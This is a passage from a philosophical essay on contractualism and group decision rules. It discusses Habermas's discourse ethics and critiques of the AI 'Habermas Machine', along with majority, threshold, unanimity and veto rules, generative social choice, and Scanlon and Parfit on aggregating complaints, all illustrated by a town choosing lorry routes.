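Rawls's answer to Dworkin succeeds, but it means the agreement adds little to the justification. Anyone who rejects the conditions of the original position can also reject the result, and some critics think the original position omits relevant reasons, such as beneficence. Rawls tests the conditions against firm moral judgements, for instance that religious intolerance is unjust, and revises either side until the two fit. He calls this fit reflective equilibrium. Reaching it may persuade a critic without showing that she agreed.

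### Habermas's principles (D) and (U)

Habermas accepted that valid norms have to be acceptable to everyone but objected to tests that one person can carry out alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out his alternative, discourse ethics. In discourse, as he defines it, people try to convince each other of a disputed claim by giving reasons. It begins when the shared understanding they normally rely on breaks down.

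His discourse principle, (D), says that a norm can claim to be valid only if it meets, or could meet, with the approval of everyone affected in their capacity as participants in such a discourse. The early version of his principle of universalisation, (U), requires that everyone affected can accept the consequences and side effects that general observance of the norm can be expected to have for everyone's interests, and that they prefer these to the consequences of known alternatives. A later version adds people's values to their interests and requires that all concerned could freely accept the consequences "jointly".

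For the town, (U) requires that the fifth resident, her neighbours and the lorry drivers be able to accept what would happen if everyone followed the rule behind statement A. They would also have to consider a known plan with soundproofing. (D) adds that they should be able to approve the rule after hearing and answering each other's reasons.

The words "could meet" mean that Habermas also relies on a hypothetical agreement. He differs from Rawls on how to find out what people could agree to. He presents (U) as a reconstruction of what people do when they argue seriously about norms, and he leaves the choice of norms to them. He criticised Rawls for designing a society's basic norms "on the drafting table" and then measuring society against them.

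The justification of these principles is contested. Habermas first hoped to derive (U) from the rules of argument and a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. According to the encyclopedia, almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation works. He later offered (U) as the hypothesis that best explains the moral point of view.

It is also unclear how much real conversation Habermas requires. The people affected by a norm may include some not yet born, so he has to let participants speak for others by imagining their points of view. At the extreme, two people could do this for everyone else, which is close to one person reasoning alone. The philosopher Christopher McMahon distinguishes people whose independent judgements happen to agree from people who reach a single judgement together. He thinks Habermas wants the second, but objects that nobody would have a reason to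 judge first if everyone had to wait for the others' verdicts.

### Whether the Habermas Machine deserves its name

Tessler and colleagues explain the Habermas Machine's name by saying Habermas proposed that agreement will emerge in the public sphere when rational people deliberate under idealised conditions. A blog post, *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), says that the book they cite contains no such statement, and that Habermas expected many political conflicts to end in a compromise or a majority vote. In his view, political agreements come about in institutions such as parliaments, while the wider public sphere remains a place of continuing dissent. The book does say that participants in a discourse must suppose that agreement is possible "in principle" if they could argue openly enough and for long enough, whereas a round with the machine takes about 15 minutes.

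The rules of discourse that Habermas borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy give a more exact test.

| Rule of discourse | A session with the Habermas Machine |
|---|---|
| Anyone able to speak and act may take part. | Organisers choose the members, usually about five. |
| Anyone may question any assertion. | Members criticise the winning draft but cannot question each other. |
| Anyone may introduce any assertion. | Members write what they like, but others meet it only if the model puts it in a draft. |
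| Anyone may express attitudes, desires and needs. | Members can do this in private. |
| No one may stop a speaker from using these rights by coercion. | Private writing gives some protection from pressure by other members. |

Palomo Hernández mainly objects that people write and rate alone, so they never have to defend a position or answer somebody else's. He concludes that a process without any argumentative exchange between participants is not deliberation. The criticism is largely right. The machine may include one person's reason in a draft that others read, but they don't know who gave it and cannot ask what it means, so the fifth resident and her neighbours never have to explain themselves to each other.

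Palomo Hernández goes further and attributes changes of opinion to the machine's "imposition" of a potential agreement. The evidence for that is weaker. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that members were just following the statements, though it is hard to be sure what persuaded people when nobody could reply.

Palomo Hernández is also right that agreement is the machine's objective, because the machine selects drafts by how highly it predicts members will rank them. Habermas's participants aim at agreement by being open to it, and their discussion can succeed without reaching it. Palomo Hernández says that the machine has failed if it does not produce agreement. In practice, it returns a winning statement even if several members dislike it. This may be worse, because a group that has not agreed still gets a text that looks like an agreement. His charge that the machine aggregates preferences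 in a utilitarian way fits the 2022 version, which averaged predicted agreement, better than the 2024 version, which uses rankings.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the participants did not choose the questions. A language model generated them from examples that the researchers had written, and the researchers then removed any likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. Habermas wanted every topic, including the procedure itself, to be open to challenge. Palomo Hernández accepts that organisers could use the machine on questions that participants had chosen, so this is a fault in the experiments and not necessarily in the tool.

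In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra notes that the experiments recorded agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect, trust or understand people who disagreed with them. He accepts that technology might optimise the search for consensus, but denies that it can optimise deliberation. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe is more hopeful about AI's benefits for deliberation, but also questions the nature of the agreement it generates.

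These critics show that the machine does not carry out a discourse in Habermas's sense. But their objections apply much less to Tessler and colleagues' other comparison, between the machine and a mediator who meets the parties separately. Separate meetings can help people who would not speak freely in front of each other, such as the resident who works for the owner of the haulage firm. A group could then discuss the machine's statement face to face, and each member would have to give the others reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

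### Estlund and Gaus on whose acceptance matters

A discourse open to everyone will include people who are malicious or who refuse to listen. Some philosophers therefore take a position between asking actual people and asking Rawls's parties, who know nothing about themselves.

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), argues that nobody may exercise coercive power over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. A racist's objection to equal treatment does not block a law, because his point of view is not qualified. But any sect could declare only its own members qualified, and its doctrines would then be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Estlund concludes that a defender of the theory has to claim that its standard of qualification is true, not merely that the people it selects accept it.

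He also argues that a refusal to consent can be void if refusing was wrong. In his example, a flight attendant tells a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. If the passenger wrongly refuses, Estlund thinks he has the same duty to follow her direction as if he had agreed. The resident who holds out for a payment might be in a similar position, though the stakes are much lower and it is less obvious that the town may ignore her refusal.

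Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), stays closer to actual people. He imagines each citizen as having reasoned fairly well, but not perfectly, from their own beliefs and values. He keeps the idealisation moderate because it makes little sense to hold people responsible for ignoring reasons they could not have discovered. A resident who rates B at 1 because he misread the map would have reason to accept B after a moderate correction. A resident with an unusual religious objection to night traffic would keep her objection.

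Several rules may pass Gaus's test of being better for every such person than no rule, and he relies on people's actual interactions over time to settle on one. How well this protects the fifth resident depends on what would happen without a rule. If drivers would use the road past her window anyway, even statement A might be no worse for her than no rule, and a ban on daytime lorries there could give her sufficient reason to accept it. Under Scanlon's test, that small improvement would not be enough if she could reasonably reject A because B would be bearable for everyone.

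### What actual endorsement can add

Rawls's parties know only general facts about sleep and noise, whereas residents know how noise affects their own sleep. This is the best reason to prefer Habermas's real discourse to Rawls's hypothetical agreement. Real participants can also correct someone else's assumptions about their interests, provided the procedure lets them answer.

Endorsement is also evidence about whether a rule will last. Rawls thinks a conception of justice should win people's willing support once they live under it, but he has to predict this from general psychology, whereas a council can ask its residents. If residents who understand the plan still rate it at 2, that is some evidence of the strains of commitment, though ratings given before the first lorry arrives are weaker evidence than ratings given a year later.

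An endorsement rate usually doesn't create the obligation that Dworkin found missing from hypothetical agreement, even though the endorsement is actual. The residents say whether they agree with a text, but none of them promises to follow it if the others do. A resident who rated B at 5 and later campaigns against it has changed her mind without breaking a contract. To get a commitment, the council would have to ask for one and tell people what they were committing to.

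Even a real commitment would not make the starting point fair. Rawls makes this point about John Locke's version of the social contract, in which the parties know their wealth, sex and social position. Locke assumed that the majority, including women and men without enough property, could rationally give up equal political rights to gain the benefits of government. Rawls thought that the better-off parties could use their position to obtain those terms. The fifth resident might likewise agree to A because the haulage firm has threatened to send its lorries past her house all day if she refuses. Behind the veil, the firm would not know which resident to threaten.

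## Majority, threshold, unanimity and veto as pass marks

Even when every resident rates a statement freely and knows what it would mean for them, the organiser has to decide how much endorsement counts as acceptance. Four out of five residents endorse statement A, which sends all the night lorries past one bedroom. It passes if the pass mark is a simple majority or 80 per cent, and fails if the mark is 90 per cent or unanimity. Economists and voting theorists have tried to justify particular pass marks, but mostly not for the reasons a contractualist would give.

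### The cost of being overruled and the cost of deciding

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine someone choosing a rule for her group before she knows what the group will decide (*The Calculus of Consent*, 1962, chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", available on Econlib). She expects some decisions to harm her interests. This expected harm falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and disappears under unanimity, because she would not agree to something that harmed her. She also expects to spend time and effort on reaching agreement, and these grow with the number of people who must agree, rising steeply near unanimity. Her best rule is the one with the lowest total of expected harm, time and effort.

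These invented figures show possible totals for a group of five. The routine decision could be about street lighting, and the severe one about lorries outside somebody's window.

| People who must agree | Cost of deciding | Cost of being overruled (routine) | Total (routine) | Cost of being overruled (severe) | Total (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 55 | 56 |
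| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 50 | 53 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 40 | 46 |
| All 5 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

She would choose four out of five for the street lighting and unanimity for the lorries. Buchanan and Tullock also conclude that no single rule suits every decision. They expect a rational person to insist on near unanimity when a decision could take away people's existing property or personal rights. In their example, a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot of land may need nearly all the neighbouring owners to agree. Sending night traffic down a quiet road is a similar change.

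The size of the possible burden matters on this approach, as it does in contractualism, but the person in the model weighs only her own expected costs. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge in Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* that if she cared only about the effort of deciding, her best rule would be dictatorship. She also expects to win some future decisions and lose others, more or less at random. A resident who knows that hers is the only road wide enough for lorries can't expect that, and the rule with the lowest costs for her neighbours over the years may have the highest costs for her.

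### The case for simple majority

The best-known argument for a simple majority is the Rae–Taylor theorem, from two 1969 articles. It concerns responsiveness, the probability that the group's decision matches what a given person wanted. According to the theorem, simple majority rule gives the highest total responsiveness across the group.

If three people want a proposal and two don't, passing it matches three people's wishes and rejecting it matches two. Majority rule always follows the larger side, so no other rule can match more wishes in any vote, or on average.

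Suppose five people are each equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, the decision matches a given person's wish about 69 per cent of the time. If four votes are needed, the figure falls to 62.5 per cent, and under unanimity it is 53 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. Unanimity does badly here because it nearly always rejects the proposal, so people who wanted it are disappointed.

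The theorem treats every match as equally valuable. Passing A matches four wishes and rejecting it matches one, even if the one person loses her sleep and the others lose only a little quiet. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) reviews a generalisation, due partly to the economist Marc Fleurbaey, that gives people different weights. A weighted majority rule then maximises the weighted total of matches. If the fifth resident's vote counted for 5 and the others' for 1 each, A would lose by 5 to 4.

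This is closer to what a contractualist would want, but the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Somebody would have to judge how serious each person's burden is before the vote, and the vote would then add little.

### How unanimity differs from the contractualist standard

Unanimity resembles the contractualist standard in that a single person can defeat a proposal under either, but under unanimity her refusal is enough, whatever her reason. Buchanan and Tullock describe each voter as having a monopoly of an essential resource, his own consent. When a rule requires only some of the group to agree, the others can respond to an exorbitant demand by seeking someone else's consent. Under unanimity they need everyone's, so voters' rewards from bargaining are "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". Under Scanlon's test, the resident gains nothing by holding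 out for a payment.

Payments can also improve a proposal. In Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock discuss a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. If the smoke costs the residents more than smoke-control equipment would, they can agree to tax themselves to pay the firm to install it, and everyone will be better off. Similarly, a town that needed the fifth resident's agreement to A would have a reason to offer her soundproofing, whereas under majority rule her neighbours could ignore her.

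But in the factory example the people who suffer from the smoke are the ones who pay. Bargaining starts with the firm free to pollute, and under unanimity the firm can refuse any change that leaves it worse off. Buchanan and Tullock say that the external cost is "only apparent and not real" if no scheme of payments could win everyone's agreement, even if organising it cost nothing. By that reasoning, smoke that made poor people ill might not count as a cost if they couldn't afford to have it removed. A contractualist would also ask whether the residents could reasonably reject the principle that lets the firm pollute.

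The lorry example shows the same bias towards existing arrangements. Suppose the lorries already use the road past the fifth resident's bedroom, and the council proposes statement B, which spreads them across all the streets. Under unanimity, any one of her four neighbours can keep the lorries where they are by refusing. The same rule would have let her block A as a new plan, but it doesn't let her end A once it is in place. Scanlon's test compares A and B in the same way whichever came first, although people may have a complaint about losing something they had good reason to rely on.

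Buchanan and Tullock also separate unanimity as a working rule from unanimity as a test. If everyone agrees to a change, that is evidence that it makes nobody worse off in their own judgment. That doesn't mean a group should require unanimity for every decision, because the effort of getting everyone to agree may outweigh the benefit. A group could even agree unanimously to decide most things by majority.

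### The people a panel misses

Unanimity also covers only the people whom the organiser asks. Suppose that 5 per cent of a town's residents would have the lorries under their windows, and the organiser picks a panel of five at random. Each pick has a 95 per cent chance of being someone who would not bear the burden, so the chance that the panel contains nobody who would is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

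The groups in DeepMind's experiments had about five members. Suppose ten people out of 200 would bear the burden of a plan, and an organiser divided the 200 at random into 40 groups of five. About 31 of the groups, or 77 per cent, would include none of the ten, so everyone in those groups could endorse the plan without any endorsement coming from a person it harms. Using many small groups therefore doesn't solve the problem if the organiser judges each group's statement separately.

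If 5 per cent of the town would bear the burden, the organiser needs a panel of at least 59 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including one or more of them, because 59 is the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. If only 1 per cent would bear it, the panel needs 299 people.

Including such a person doesn't help her much if the pass mark is below unanimity. A random panel of 59 would contain about three people who live beside the road. If all three refused and everyone else agreed, the endorsement rate would be about 95 per cent, which meets any pass mark up to that figure. Requiring unanimity would let any one of them stop the plan, but a larger panel is also more likely to include somebody who refuses for no good reason. If 2 per cent of people would reject any draft, a panel of five has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 59 has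 about a 70 per cent chance.

Random selection suits an organiser who wants to estimate how popular a statement is. Inviting someone from beside each possible road would be a more efficient way to find the most serious complaint, but the percentage who endorsed the plan would no longer estimate support across the town.

### Letting a proposal pass without endorsing it

Because it is hard to win everyone's support, many international bodies use a non-opposition rule. Members can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, and it passes unless someone vetoes it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (Van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) studies this rule in theory and in the meetings of the countries that govern Antarctica by treaty.

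A proposal can pass under this rule without any active support. If all five residents rated a plan 4, the middle of the scale, and nobody wanted to block it, it would pass with an endorsement rate of zero. Van Elteren and Kleshnina distinguish several reasons for standing aside. A member may like the proposal mildly but not enough to say so in public, dislike it mildly but see no benefit in blocking it, or want to block it but fear losing other members' cooperation later. Sometimes the proposer has already weakened the text to avoid a veto. The minutes can look the same in all of these cases.

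In their model, a member vetoes only when its dislike of the proposal exceeds its total losses from vetoing. In one illustration, the member loses 0.5 by giving up the benefit of reaching a decision, 0.5 by taking a public stance and 0.25 by using the veto, for a total of 1.25. A member whose dislike measures 1 therefore stands aside, while one whose dislike measures 1.5 vetoes unless it would also lose at least 0.25 in future cooperation. These figures do not come from the Antarctic records. In general, the member least willing to let a proposal pass determines how demanding the proposal can be, however many others support or oppose it.

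The records suggest that non-opposition favours existing arrangements. Van Elteren and Kleshnina examined 1,595 working papers submitted since 1991 and classified 366 of them as proposals to revise an arrangement or create one. Of these, 80 per cent of the revisions and 38 per cent of the new arrangements were adopted at the meeting where they were submitted. After allowing for period, subject and agenda item, the gap was 28 percentage points.

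Among proposals with enough follow-up, however, the figures within two meetings were 97 and 83 per cent. Under some ways of classifying the papers, the remaining difference could have been chance. So the rule may delay new arrangements more than it prevents them. Other explanations are possible, since many revisions follow a schedule and countries can only revise what they have already accepted.

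One member can hold up a new arrangement, as happened with special protection for the emperor penguin. In 2022 every member of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee except China supported the protection. In 2025 China co-proposed a revised plan for one penguin colony, which passed, but the species still had no special protection after the 2026 meeting. China may have good reasons for its objection, but it could have blocked the proposal without them.

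Passing a measure also doesn't guarantee that members will carry it out. The treaty countries adopted measures on tourism insurance in 2004 and environmental liability in 2005, and neither has entered into force.

Standing aside lets a resident who doesn't want to praise a plan say that she will live with it, which is more informative than a forced yes or no. But the organiser has to record standing aside separately from support. If 100 decisions passed, and the minutes showed that someone stood aside in 20 and everyone actively supported 30, but were unclear about the other 50, the share with at least one person standing aside could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. Private rating forms avoid some of this uncertainty.

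### Which assumptions lead to a threshold

The most familiar pass mark is a threshold, or fixed percentage. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Chris Dong, Sonja Kraiczy and colleagues work out which assumptions commit someone to using one. They study rules that take every person's ratings and approvals and return the set of options to which the group consents, which may include every option or none. They prove that a rule is a threshold rule if and only if it satisfies four axioms, or formal conditions.

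| Axiom | What it requires | What a contractualist would say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of other candidates | Whether an option passes depends only on what people think of that option. | A new alternative can make an option rejectable, as soundproofing did with statement B. |
| Equality | Two options that everyone rates the same must both pass or both fail. | People can give the same ratings to options that impose very different burdens. |
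| Anonymity | Swapping people's answers around makes no difference. | It matters whether the dissenter lives beside the road. |
| Approval monotonicity | Extra approval never makes a passing option fail. | This is harmless, since approval does not create a complaint. |

The proof is useful because anyone who objects to thresholds must reject at least one of its four conditions. A contractualist would reject the first three. Some voting theorists also have doubts about anonymity. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, which applies voting theory to the control of AI, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe that an AI system may affect some people more than others, and that people may then deserve different consideration, which anonymity would rule out.

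The axioms also don't determine the level of the threshold. Dong and colleagues suggest that some settings may demand 90 per cent and others only 40. Whatever the level, a minority too small to bring approval below it cannot block anything. At 80 per cent, every option that the same four residents like would pass, even if the fifth resident hated each one.

### Vetoes in proportion to a group's size

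To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core. As *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) explains, Moulin let each group of voters veto a number of options in proportion to its size, and showed that at least one option always remains. With two voters, the remaining options are those in the top half of both rankings, except any that both voters rank below the same other option.

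The new version, the Disapproval Veto Core, also takes account of what people find acceptable. A group S of people, out of *n* in total, can block an option *c* if all of them disapprove of it and

$$\mu(B_S(c)) > 1 - \frac{|S|}{n}$$

Here |S| is the number of people in the group, and μ(B_S(c)) is the share of all the options that every member prefers to *c*. One person out of five can therefore block an option she disapproves of if she prefers more than four-fifths of the options to it.

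Suppose the fifth resident disapproves of A and ranks it last, while her four neighbours approve of it. If there are five drafts, she prefers four of them to A, which is exactly four-fifths, so she can't block it. If there are six, she prefers five of them to A, which is more than four-fifths, so she can. The language model could therefore give her a veto by writing one more paraphrase of statement B. A lone dissenter can block her last choice only if there are more drafts than people. In a town of a thousand, that means at least 1,001 drafts.

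Her veto therefore depends on the number of alternatives and not on the weight of her complaint. In the town where the road runs through empty fields, the resident holding out for a payment also disapproves of A and ranks it last, so she gets the same veto in the same circumstances. With 16 drafts, the number the Habermas Machine writes at a time, the resident beside the road could block the three she liked least. If lorries passed her house under all 16, she could not block the other 13.

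*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) treats the statements a generative model could write as a practically unlimited supply with an unknown distribution, and gives a method that samples from it to find a statement in, or close to, the proportional veto core. Because the method doesn't count a particular set of drafts, one more paraphrase makes no difference. But the fifth resident's veto depends on what the model tends to write. If 30 per cent of its statements are as bad for her as A, she prefers at most 70 per cent of them to A, and can't block A alone.

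### Adjusting the veto

The Disapproval Veto Core can pass a draft that nobody approves of. Suppose five residents consider six drafts. Each resident ranks a different draft last, and all five rank the sixth draft second-last. They disapprove of their last two choices and approve of the rest. Each resident blocks his or her last choice, but no group can block the sixth draft, so it passes with no approvals while the other five fail with four approvals each.

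Dong and colleagues therefore propose the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option instead of with the whole population. A group S, all of whom disapprove of an option with s approvals, can block it if

$$\frac{|S|}{s} > 1 - \mu(B_S(c))$$

An option with no approvals fails automatically. If more people disapprove than approve, the left side is greater than 1 and the option fails. No option can therefore pass with less than half the group's approval. The rule is only slightly more generous to small minorities than the Disapproval Veto Core. Four of the five residents approve of A, so the fifth can block it if she prefers more than three-quarters of the drafts to it.

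| Number of drafts | Share she prefers to A | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | A passes | A passes |
| 4 | 3/4 | A passes | A passes |
| 5 | 4/5 | A passes | She blocks A |
| 6 | 5/6 | She blocks A | She blocks A |
| 16 | 15/16 | She blocks A | She blocks A |

The change also removes an odd effect, in which an additional opponent can help a draft pass. Suppose there are six drafts and a sixth resident arrives who disapproves of A but prefers only three of the other drafts to it. To block A alone, the original dissenter must now prefer more than five-sixths of the drafts to it, and she prefers exactly five-sixths. She and the newcomer can't block it together either, because they agree on too few better drafts. A therefore passes under the Disapproval Veto Core. Under the approval-weighted version, she can still block A because it still has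 four approvals.

Dong and colleagues add a rule for cases where some options are clearly better than others. If everyone approves of at least one option, the rule excludes every option that anyone disapproves of. Since all five residents endorse B, the rule would exclude A even if there were only two drafts. Like the minimum rating, it gives the same answer in both towns.

### How the rules behaved on real preferences

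The team tested the rules on five collections of preferences. One contained 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. The other four came from nine surveys of voters in political elections, a survey about who should receive donated kidneys first, Moral Machine's questions about driverless cars, and simulated elections.

The researchers measured how badly an option treated a minority by calculating how far they could scale up everyone's veto before some group could block the option. A score below 1 means a group could block it with less than the standard veto. A scores about 0.83 with six drafts and exactly 1 with five.

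| Preferences | Cases | Simple majority passed an option scoring below 1 | Disapproval Veto Core passed an option with under half approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidneys | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core did neither in any case. The researchers had proved that it couldn't, so the experiments mainly show how often the simpler rules fail on realistic preferences. Simple majority left minorities without proportional protection in more than half of the kidney cases but in none of the elections. In a typical election, only 4 per cent of voters approved of the least popular option that the Disapproval Veto Core passed. The approval-weighted rule passed about as many options as simple majority did, so protecting minorities did not make it much stricter.

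In these results, a minority counts as protected when it can block what it ranks low, whatever the reason. The researchers also assume that people answer truthfully. This is a strong assumption for a veto rule, since the resident who wants a payment can veto a plan she finds acceptable by claiming to disapprove of it.

### Several statements instead of one

These pass marks are all used to decide whether one statement represents the whole group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes a method that produces a slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the members.

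The slate has to meet a condition called balanced justified representation, which prevents a group large enough to deserve a statement from being ignored entirely. If 100 people share a slate of five statements, each statement represents 20 of them. The slate fails if another statement would give each of at least 20 people a certain level of satisfaction, while the statements that represent them leave them all below that level.

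The condition can favour specific statements over a vague compromise. Suppose two people share a slate of two statements. Each rates their own favourite 3 and the other's favourite 0, and both rate each of two compromise statements 2. Only the slate of the two favourites meets the condition.

To build a slate, a language model estimates how much each person would agree with a statement, and writes new statements for groups of people with similar views. In a later version of the work, Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy. They collected opinions from 100 US residents in August 2024 and produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship.

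They then asked another 100 residents how well each statement captured their views, and assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it less than "well". For a slate that GPT-4o wrote from the same opinions in a single step, the first figure was 78.

Each person rated the statement that the researchers had matched to them, so the 84 per cent figure is not an endorsement rate for any one statement. Participants rated how well the text expressed their opinion, not whether they would accept it as a policy. Across all ten statements, the average rating was 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 6, below "well". People on both sides of the abortion debate could be satisfied with the slate because none of them had to accept the other side's statement.

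Fish and colleagues recommend a further check when the stakes are high. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement showed that the slate had ignored a large enough group. Dissenters could therefore challenge the result only as part of such a group. With five residents and two statements, a group needs at least three members to have a claim. If the four supporters of A like no other statement better, a slate of two versions of A would meet the condition, even though neither version would represent the fifth resident.

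A longer slate protects smaller groups, and with five statements she would be entitled to one of her own. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, so a slate can combine long statements with short ones. The council could learn what its residents think from a slate containing both A and B, but it would still have to choose between them because the lorries have to go somewhere.

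## Dissenters who are reasonable but outnumbered

When the council has to pick a route, the resident with the strongest complaint may lose the vote. Contractualists find such cases hardest to judge when everyone else gains a little from her loss. Suppose under statement A the lorries wake only the resident beside the road, seven nights a week. Under statement B they wake each of the five residents, including her, one night a week. If the council chooses A instead of B, each of her four neighbours has one more good night a week, and she has six fewer.

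Now suppose the town has 10,000 residents, and enough lorries that B would wake each of them one night a week. Choosing A over B gives 9,999 people one more good night a week and takes six from the dissenter. The endorsement rate for A could rise from 80 to 99.99 per cent, although her loss is the same as before.

### Jones in the transmitter room

*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's example of such a conflict. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, but many people are watching a World Cup match that has an hour left. Jones's injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait.

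A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would have the rescuers wait if there were enough viewers for their combined enjoyment to exceed Jones's suffering. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, because each viewer can complain only about missing a quarter of an hour of football, which is far less serious than Jones's complaint, however many viewers there are. If a million viewers voted to keep the broadcast on and only Jones objected, the endorsement rate would be 99.9999 per cent.

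Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, calls the rule behind this reasoning the Individualist Restriction. Someone who rejects a principle may appeal only to what it implies for herself or for any other single person. In a passage Parfit quotes, Scanlon explains that the sum of the smaller benefits has no weight because "there is no individual who enjoys these benefits". Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, takes a similar point from C. S. Lewis, who imagined two people in a room with equally bad toothache and noted that neither suffers twice the pain.

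The strict form of the restriction requires the council to compare the woman's six nights with one neighbour's single night, so she can reasonably reject A whether she has 4 neighbours or 9,999. Any method that weights opinions by how many people hold them, as the Habermas Machine's first drafts roughly did, would give her opinion almost no weight in the larger town.

Scanlon expects his readers to share his judgement about Jones. Bertram allows that some members of Harvard's philosophy department might turn off the transmitter, but he thinks the example fails as an appeal to commonly held convictions.

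### Saving the greater number

The restriction has a different problem when the complaints are equally strong. Politika describes a case in which the tide is about to cover two small islands, with one person on the first and two on the second. Someone with a yacht can reach only one island in time. Most people think she should save the two. But if she compares the people one against one, they tie, because each stands to lose a life.

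According to Otsuka's *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (2000), the philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the rescuer should toss a fair coin, because treating people with equal concern and respect means giving each of them an equal chance.

Scanlon tried to avoid this result in 1998 without adding lives together. With one person on each island, the rescuer could go to either. If she could still go to either after a second person joined one island, she would be acting as though that person were not there. The second person could therefore object to any principle that permitted saving the single person, so the extra life breaks the tie.

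Otsuka replied that this argument relies on the claim of a group. Taken alone, the second person's claim is as strong as the claim of the person on the other island. It breaks the tie only when the rescuer considers it together with the companion's claim. Scanlon now accepts this criticism. He says the complaint about making no difference is not a further personal reason, but it does show that comparing one person with one other person leaves out somebody's reasons.

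His new argument starts from the fact that a single person's reasons can add up. A father deciding whether to stay late at work may have one reason to go home because his wife wants help, and another because his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice. In the same way, the person alone on the first island must consider the reasons of both people on the second. One of those reasons balances his own reason for wanting to live, and the other remains. He therefore can't reasonably reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the two.

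Scanlon needs a further step to show that the rescuer must save the larger group. Suppose four people are on one island and three are on another. One of the four wants to reject a principle that permits saving the three, and she may cite only her own life as her reason. But rejecting the principle would also save her three companions, whose reasons balance those of the three people on the other island. Her reason is no stronger than before, but nothing now outweighs it, and each of her companions can make the same argument.

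Other people's reasons can add up to make it unreasonable for someone to reject a principle, but nobody can reject a principle by citing a total. The argument also works only where everyone stands to lose the same thing. Applying it to the lorries would require deciding how many people with one broken night each balance one person with six. Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a smaller number of greater ones.

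Scanlon has also changed his explanation of the transmitter room case. He used to say that the viewers' complaints could not be added together. He now says that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. The television company has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it. But relieving Jones's pain is clearly a good enough reason to disappoint them, so the company has no obligation to them in this case that could be multiplied by their number. Their number does matter when the company schedules routine maintenance, which it should do when few people are watching.

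### Parfit's case for dropping the restriction

Parfit thinks Scanlon misunderstood where utilitarians go wrong. In Parfit's view, their mistake is that they don't care how benefits and burdens are distributed, not that they count numbers. He illustrates this with two cases in which doctors must choose whom to treat among Jack and several other people, all aged 25.

| | With no treatment | If the doctors treat Jack fully | If the doctors choose the other treatment |
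|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Jack lives to 30, the others to 70 | Everyone lives to 70 | Jack lives to 30, the others to 75 |
| Case Two | Everyone lives to 30 | Jack lives to 70, the others to 30 | Everyone lives to 35 |

Under the strict restriction, the doctors should give Jack his 40 extra years in both cases, because nobody else stands to gain more than five. Parfit finds this fairly plausible in Case One if there are eight, twelve or twenty others, but too extreme if there are very many. Even where he agrees with the conclusion, he thinks the restriction gives the wrong reason for it. In his view, Jack has the stronger claim because he would die at 30 while the others would live to 70.

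In Case Two everyone is equally badly off, but the restriction still requires the doctors to give Jack 40 years rather than five years each to Jack and a million other people. Parfit calls this clearly false. He thinks five years each would be better even if only six or seven other people received them. The others must therefore be able to reject a principle that favours Jack by speaking on behalf of their group.

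He proposes that Scanlon drop the restriction and give more weight to what he calls the Contractualist Priority View, on which people have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are. The woman beside the road is like Jack in Case One, since under A she would sleep much worse than anyone else. That gives her complaint extra weight, but the complaints of enough neighbours could still outweigh it.

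Case Two is like a town where a factory already wakes all 10,000 residents every night. The council can pay to soundproof one house completely, or to stop the factory's machines one night a week. Under the strict restriction it should soundproof the house, because one household would gain seven quiet nights a week and nobody else would gain more than one. So the restriction protects whoever has the most to gain or lose, even if that person is no worse off than anybody else. Parfit's objection seems right in this case, but it does not show that the council may sacrifice the woman beside the road to give her neighbours slightly quieter nights.

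### Complaints that are close enough to count

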